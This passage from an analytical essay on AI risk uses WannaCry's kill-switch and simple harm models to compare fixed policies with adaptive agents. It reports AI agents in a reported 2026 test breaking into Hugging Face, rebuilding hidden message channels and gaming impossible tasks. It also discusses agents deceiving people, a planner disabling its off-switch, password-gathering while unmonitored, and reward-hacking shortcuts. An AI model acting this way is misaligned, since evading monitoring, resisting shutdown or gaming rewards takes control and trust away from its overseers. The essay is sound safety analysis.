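This "kill-switch" had a large effect. The National Audit Office found that the worm had infected some organisations without locking them out because the researcher had registered the domain. The worm locked 34 trusts out, 29 of them in two regions, the North and the Midlands and East. NHS England believes this is because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before the domain was responding. This is plausible but untested, and infected trusts also tended to be larger than average. Registering the domain did not unlock computers that were already locked. Two hospitals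 were still turning away some emergency patients on the following Tuesday, and NHS England did not close the incident until Friday 19 May.

Each copy of the worm was built to continue if the domain did not respond and stop if it did, and registering the domain did not change this policy. Nor did it change what the worm's actions would achieve, since a copy that continued would still have locked its computer. A planner that wanted computers locked, and understood this, would have had no reason to stop. The copies stopped because the researcher had produced an observation for which their stored action was to stop, even though stopping defeated the worm's apparent purpose.

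Updating the computers was a more ordinary rule change, because it stopped the worm's same actions from working. Microsoft had issued the necessary update in March 2017, and the health service's IT body had sent alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April. Most of the infected devices could have had the update but did not. Neither the update nor the registration required anyone to counter new tactics while the worm was running, because it could not change what it did.

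Within days, security researchers found altered versions of the worm. Some checked a different domain and others had no check at all, while the original copies kept contacting the old domain and stopping. Whoever made the new versions, whether the original authors or someone else, had responded to the change, so the adaptation took place in the making of the worm and not in any copy. This matters to someone defending a hospital because registering the domain stopped one version, while the update also protected against altered versions that relied on the same weakness.

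The defenders could adapt too, but they were slow on the first day. Trusts began to report problems late in the morning. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm and decided at 6:45 pm that it would lead the response. By then, the malware's fixed routine had done most of its damage to the trusts. The health department had a plan for a cyber attack, but nobody had tested it locally, so trusts reported the attack to various bodies, including the police. Many couldn't use email, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. By Sunday evening, 44% of family doctors' practices had installed the necessary updates.

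In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt an internal service, which wiped the agents' unauthorized message board, and that agents had found a new way to exchange messages by 8 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that, unlike copies of WannaCry, looked for other routes to a passing score when their tasks proved impossible, shared what they found and changed their approach.

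### What single cases can show

WannaCry shows that a fixed routine can do great harm, even to people it was not aimed at, and that a change its makers had apparently not prepared for can stop it within a day. But one case can't show how often fixed routines do great harm or how often a simple change stops them. We know about WannaCry only because of its size. A worm that locked only a few computers would not have led to a national inquiry. Similarly, Fabre's wasp became famous for repeating her visit forty times, while Teschner's wasps, which stopped after three or four, did not. Estimating how often fixed malware does serious damage would require counting all the worms released over some period, including those that failed on the first machine they reached.

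## Which verdict matters for risk

WannaCry spread for several hours before a researcher registered the domain that stopped it. The worm's inability to adapt did not help hospitals during those hours, but it helped a lot once the domain responded, because copies that could reach the domain had no other way to continue.

Until someone responds to a system, the harm it does depends on what its policy achieves in the current environment, which a measure of outcomes can capture. Once a response changes that environment, further harm depends on how the system handles the change, which is closer to what a causal test examines.

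### Harm before and after a response

Suppose two systems each do 10 units of harm a day for up to 30 days. At the end of day 3, defenders introduce a countermeasure. The first system has a fixed policy, which the countermeasure stops completely, so it does 30 units of harm in total. The second adapts and continues to do 5 units a day, so it does 30 + 27 × 5 = 165 units.

More generally, if a system does h units of harm a day, has T days, meets a countermeasure after t days and then keeps a fraction r of its effect,

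total harm = ht + rh(T − t).

Here r is 0 for the fixed policy and 0.5 for the adaptive system. How much this matters depends on the timing.

| Course of events | Fixed policy | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure after day 3 | 30 | 165 |
| Countermeasure after day 15 | 150 | 225 |
| Countermeasure after day 29 | 290 | 295 |
| All 300 units of harm happen on day 1 | 300 | 300 |

A fast fixed policy can also do more harm than a slow adaptive one. At 60 units of harm a day, it does 180 units before the countermeasure arrives on day 3.

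The example assumes that the countermeasure stops the fixed policy completely. An old policy sometimes still works under new rules, as the thermostat's does with a weaker heater. If the countermeasure only halves the fixed policy's effect, that system also reaches 165 units, with no change to its policy. The example also assumes that the defenders respond to both systems on the same day. An adaptive system might detect that people are looking for it and hide. If this delayed the countermeasure until the end of day 10, the adaptive system's total would rise to 100 + 20 × 5 = 200 units.

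There are four main views about what matters most for risk: whether a system adapts, what outcomes it can bring about, what created it, and how it works inside.

### Goals in conditions nobody foresaw

The case for caring about adaptation starts with fears about advanced AI. Kenton and colleagues give two reasons why a competent goal-directed agent might be dangerous. Its behaviour can go badly wrong in conditions its designers did not anticipate, and it may pursue instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or keeping itself running, which help with almost any other goal. Both reasons bear mainly on the harm a system does after people respond to it, since a system that pursues a result will look for another way to reach it when someone blocks the first.

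Passing the causal test does not by itself make a system dangerous, since the mouse that relearns the cheese's location also passes. The AI researcher Richard Ngo requires much more of a goal-directed system. Kenton and colleagues list his criteria as self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions for their results), scale, coherence and flexibility. Joseph Carlsmith's argument that advanced AI might seek power concerns systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do. For worries like these, adaptation is closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one.

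*Agents are dangerous*, a page from a wiki on agent foundations, gives another reason to worry about agents in particular. An agent with a general-purpose search can optimize anything its model of the world covers, whereas a recording can do only what its maker stored in it. According to the page, it is very unclear how far this holds for systems that have such a structure only approximately. This is a large gap, because every system people could actually build has the structure only approximately.

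If adaptation in pursuit of goals is the main danger, developers could try to leave it out. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that current training methods could produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. They would rather build a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that helps researchers and can also serve as a guardrail against AI agents. The guardrail would still need to respond to new information, because those agents may look for ways around it, but it could assess each proposed action on the available evidence without having a goal of its own.

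One difficulty with this proposal is that the people using the system would still have goals. One reader of *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggested that systems without goals might be good at defending people against goal-directed ones. Another replied that humans are not generally safe agents either. AI without goals could quickly change people's surroundings beyond what they could handle safely, and its creators could then blame the users.

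This is a good argument against assuming that a non-agentic system is safe, but it doesn't show that agency adds nothing to the risk. When a countermeasure blocks a tool that can't adapt, a person has to notice, find an alternative and decide to go ahead. This takes time, and some people will refuse.

Shah, who wrote the essay, has a different doubt. If people call a system goal-directed only because they have no better model of it, they have little reason to conclude that it will accumulate power, and he points out that a system could in principle be intelligent without doing so. Evidence that a system adapts to one kind of change is therefore only weak evidence that it would resist shutdown.

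### Plans that work in anyone's hands

A plan can do the same harm whoever carries it out. Someone who read the 20 stored levers off the recording and pulled them in order would also reach the end of the corridor. Yudkowsky applies this point to systems that state plans but leave people to carry them out, which Ngo had suggested as a possible way to reduce the risk. Yudkowsky thinks this would hardly help if the plans were powerful enough to save the world. If the plans were too weak to have great consequences, he thinks the system would be about as useful as a rock.

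Veedrac develops a similar view in the essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. It describes an imaginary language model that seems safe because it has no wants, no memory between queries and only about ten seconds' worth of human thought each time it runs. A user asks the model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it names two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

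If the user ran this program, it might crash or place many unwanted orders. In Veedrac's worst case, some of the new code improves the program itself. Soon many programs are querying the model, and the best-organized group starts recording its results and shuts down the others. The model has not changed and never had any of this as a goal. It was only good at answering questions, and a good answer happened to be a program that acts as an agent.

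The worst harm in this story begins only after an adaptive system starts running. In the actual ending, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac accepts that refusing would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to persuade the user, and that without an agent it is easier to abstain from optimizing the wrong things. Shah makes a related point that if a system only states plans, a plan that caused extinction would have to be so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't realize what it would do.

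Veedrac replies by continuing the story. The user forbids the model to call itself, so it suggests calling a different model. The user then asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, and the advice leads to self-replicating machines that anyone with the right instructions could use to kill everybody. Finally, the user asks only for improvements to existing technology, and the resulting computers make it easier for somebody else to build a dangerous AI. The last two cases don't require the model to act. They are only imagined, but they show that refusing to run an agent does not remove the danger of a very capable adviser.

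A commenter on the essay reads it as claiming that agency and optimization power are independent, and calls this "clearly false" on any reasonable definitions. The corridor results suggest that whether the two are independent depends on how much the environment varies, since the recording matches the planner's score when the wiring is fixed but does no better than chance when it is random. The commenter is therefore right about varied environments, and most plans to do large-scale harm would have to work in that kind of environment.

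Yudkowsky argues that fixed plans are hard to write for the real world because a rulebook that got good results without anyone reasoning about results would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". Such a rulebook is a history table. A fixed plan is therefore most dangerous when its harmful part is short or takes place somewhere predictable.

A high outcome score does not by itself indicate danger. For example, correctly measuring a rod's length to the nearest atom would score high, because a random guess would almost never be that accurate, but the measurement is harmless.

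### Makers who can write another table

After defenders block a fixed policy, its maker may be able to write another. Suppose the maker of the fixed policy in the 30-day example needs five days to write each replacement, and the defenders block every version after three days. A version works on days 1–3, 9–11, 17–19 and 25–27, so the total harm is 120 units. If each replacement takes only one day, a version works on 23 of the 30 days and the total is 230 units, compared with 165 for the adaptive system. So a series of fixed policies can do more harm than an adaptive system if their maker replaces them quickly enough. Altered versions of WannaCry appeared within days.

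A successful table doesn't show that its maker could make another. The maker may have copied the right levers from someone else's list, or may be unavailable when the wiring changes. A good table is unlikely to arise by chance, so it is evidence that something fitted it to its environment, but that process may have ended long ago.

The creation process matters for future harm only if it is still running and can respond. Defenders need to find out whether the maker is still active and will learn why the old policy failed, and how long a new one takes to write. If they can't find out, it is safer to plan for a replacement than to assume one successful countermeasure has ended the threat.

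A training run can have the same effect as a persistent maker, even if the developers mean well. Suppose the developers notice that a system gets its reward through a harmful shortcut, so they block the shortcut and resume training with the same reward. Training may then produce a policy that uses another shortcut, because the reward still favours any policy that gets the result. The frozen policy from each run may be unable to adapt, but the developers will face a series of different policies. To end the series, they would have to change what they reward.

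### Structure and untested inputs

As the AlphaGo example showed, the best reason to look inside a system is that its structure helps predict what it will do on untested inputs. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* adds that knowing about structure could also guide training. If selecting for a certain behaviour tends to produce an agent-like structure, developers could avoid selecting for that behaviour, because the structure could be dangerous elsewhere even though the behaviour might be harmless wherever they tested it.

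Behavioural measures also have a weakness that examining a policy's internal workings might correct. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores for goal-directedness if they choose different actions at the start and so end up in different parts of the environment. They think researchers who could work out the algorithm inside a neural network might be able to tell which variables the network pursues, even in situations it hasn't yet met. In 2024 they described such research as in its infancy.

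One commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* objected that, for predicting a system, knowing which algorithm it contains almost always matters more than knowing whether it contains a table or an algorithm. The commenter also thought people could test an unknown system on such a broad range of inputs that its structure usually wouldn't matter. The author replied that this seemed fair and that they didn't substantively disagree.

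The objection is right that the word "table" is of little use in predicting how a system will behave. The history table and the position table behave differently after an announced swap of levers. It is more useful to know which inputs a system reads and how its actions depend on them.

Broad testing leaves gaps because some inputs are too dangerous to try. To find out what a system would do if it could copy itself to computers outside its developers' control, the developers would have to give it that opportunity. A simulation is safer, but the system may be able to recognize it as one. Evidence about the system's structure is most valuable in such cases, but also hardest to check.

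### Tables that expect countermeasures

A table can contain entries for the countermeasures that its maker expects. Suppose a third system in the 30-day example has a stored response to the first countermeasure that preserves half the system's effect. It does 165 units of harm, as much as the adaptive system. Defenders who have tried only this countermeasure can't tell the two systems apart.

A second countermeasure that the table's maker did not foresee would make the prepared table and the adaptive system reach different totals. If it arrives at the end of day 10, the table stops after 30 + 7 × 5 = 65 units. An adaptive system that again keeps half its remaining effect does another 20 × 2.5 = 50 units and reaches 115.

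The number of entries such a table needs depends on how the countermeasures interact. If the defenders have ten countermeasures and the right response to each never changes, ten extra entries are enough. If the right response depends on everything the defenders have done so far, the table needs many more, since there are 30,240 possible sequences of five different countermeasures. So prepared tables are practical against a few standard countermeasures but much less so against defenders who combine them in unusual ways.

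A response does the same harm whether it was stored or worked out at the time. The difference matters for predicting what will happen next, because a stored response is evidence only that the policy's maker foresaw one countermeasure. Defenders may therefore learn more from trying a countermeasure that nobody has used before than from repeating a familiar one.

### Frozen models that respond during a run

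A language model can read about a countermeasure and act differently in the same run, even though its frozen weights may make it look like a fixed policy. The modeller's choice of variables determines whether the causal test counts this as a change of policy, but it doesn't affect the harm. If the model finds a workaround that preserves half of the model's harmful effect, the total harm is 165 units, even without retraining.

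The rest of the system matters as much as the weights. A single query to Veedrac's model takes moments, and the model retains nothing afterwards. The programs that query it do the adapting, by keeping records and using one answer to write the next question. Veedrac describes the system as evolving "around the model". Freezing the weights removes only one way of adapting if the developer still provides long runs, stored notes and a way for copies to exchange messages. The agents in the July 2026 incident could share what they found and change their approach.

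Freezing the weights still has some use because test results apply to the same weights that people later use, and a model can't carry what it learns into the next run unless something outside the weights stores it. Developers can therefore limit adaptation by shortening runs, erasing notes or separating copies from one another. These limits also make the system less useful, and they don't prevent harm that can be done in a single run.

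A frozen model may respond to some changes and not to others. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested adjusted to a new task but often kept using an outdated request format, even when shown the correct one. Such a model has no single value of r, so developers would have to measure r separately for each countermeasure they plan to rely on.

### Whether to deploy a system

When developers decide whether to deploy a system, they should first consider what it could do before anyone would notice and respond. If it could cause serious, irreversible harm within a day, it needs the same precautions whether or not it is an agent. For example, failing the causal test for agency doesn't make a fixed policy with access to a power grid acceptable to deploy.

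If the harm would be slow and people could reverse it, adaptation matters much more. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of being harmful in the way described in the 30-day example. The expected harm is 3 units for the fixed policy and 16.5 for the adaptive one. If each would bring benefits worth 10 units, only the fixed policy would be worth deploying. This is a reason to prefer a non-agentic system when it can do the same job. But the result depends on how quickly people respond. If they need 29 days, the expected harms are 29 and 29.5 units, and neither system is worth deploying.

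MacDermott and colleagues hope that measuring goal-directedness will help companies monitor their systems. They acknowledge that someone could use such a measure to build a more dangerous system, but they think it adds little risk because that person could already train a system to pursue an openly harmful goal. A low score would be useful evidence in deployment decisions but not proof of safety, since they warn that the score may be misleadingly low if the system pursues a variable nobody thought to measure.

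### Whether shutdown will work

Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a decision problem in which a person can override an agent's decision, and only the resulting action affects the world. They find an arrow from the mechanism of overriding to the agent's policy, because an agent that didn't use its information about how people might override it would generally do worse at its goal. An adaptive system that has information about its off-switch may therefore take the switch into account.

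Suppose a planner gets 10 points for finishing a task, and its operator will switch it off before the end with probability s. The planner can disable the switch by giving up 1 point. Its expected score is 10(1 − s) if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it. It will therefore leave the switch alone when s is 0.05 but disable it when s is 0.5, so the switch fails in the case where the operator is more likely to use it.

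A fixed policy that doesn't read s will do the same thing in both cases. This is reassuring if its stored actions leave the switch alone, but its maker may have included "disable the switch" as the first step. To know whether shutdown will work on a fixed policy, someone has to read the stored actions or try the switch under the same conditions. For an adaptive system, they also have to consider how it would act if it expected the switch to get in its way.

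Even if shutdown works on one copy, other copies may still be running, and the maker may start a new one. Shutdown also doesn't reverse harm that has already happened. For example, registering WannaCry's domain did not unlock the computers that were already locked.

### Whether a patch will hold

Defenders can check a patch against a fixed policy by replaying the old attack. If the policy is a recording, one replay under the same conditions is enough. If it is a table with several branches, they have to try each branch that the patched system might trigger, or find and repair the weakness that all the branches depend on.

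For an adaptive system, a replay shows only that the old method no longer works. A better test would tell the system about the patch and give it time to look for another way in. Even then, a failed attempt is limited evidence, because the system might succeed with more time or better tools.

A patch that stops every existing copy may still fail against the next version. If the maker is still active, the patch will probably be useful only until the maker finds a new weakness.

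### Whether passing tests in one environment is reassuring

If a system completes 1,000 independent test runs without doing harm, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of later runs under the same conditions will be harmful. This holds for both agents and lookup tables, as long as the system doesn't change. A rate of 0.3% may still be too high, since it would mean 3,000 harmful runs in a million.

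The calculation gives no guarantee for different conditions. In 1,000 test runs at s = 0.05, the planner with the off-switch would leave the switch alone every time, but at s = 0.5 it would disable the switch in every run. More tests at s = 0.05 would not have revealed this. A fixed policy that doesn't read s is more predictable in this respect, but it may fail dangerously because it keeps taking the same actions when they no longer have the same effects.

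MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that may help detect long-term goals in short tests. Suppose the whole connection between a system's decisions and a distant result runs through some earlier variables. The system will then score at least as high for goal-directedness towards those variables as towards the distant result. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore also appear goal-directed with respect to tomorrow.

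The theorem helps testers only if they measure the right variables and observe the system under conditions in which it would pursue the goal. If a planner would start gathering passwords only when nobody was monitoring it, a fully monitored test would not reveal this. Testers who want evidence about adaptation should therefore vary conditions that could change which actions best serve the goal, such as the monitoring, the off-switch and the available tools, and tell the system about each change.
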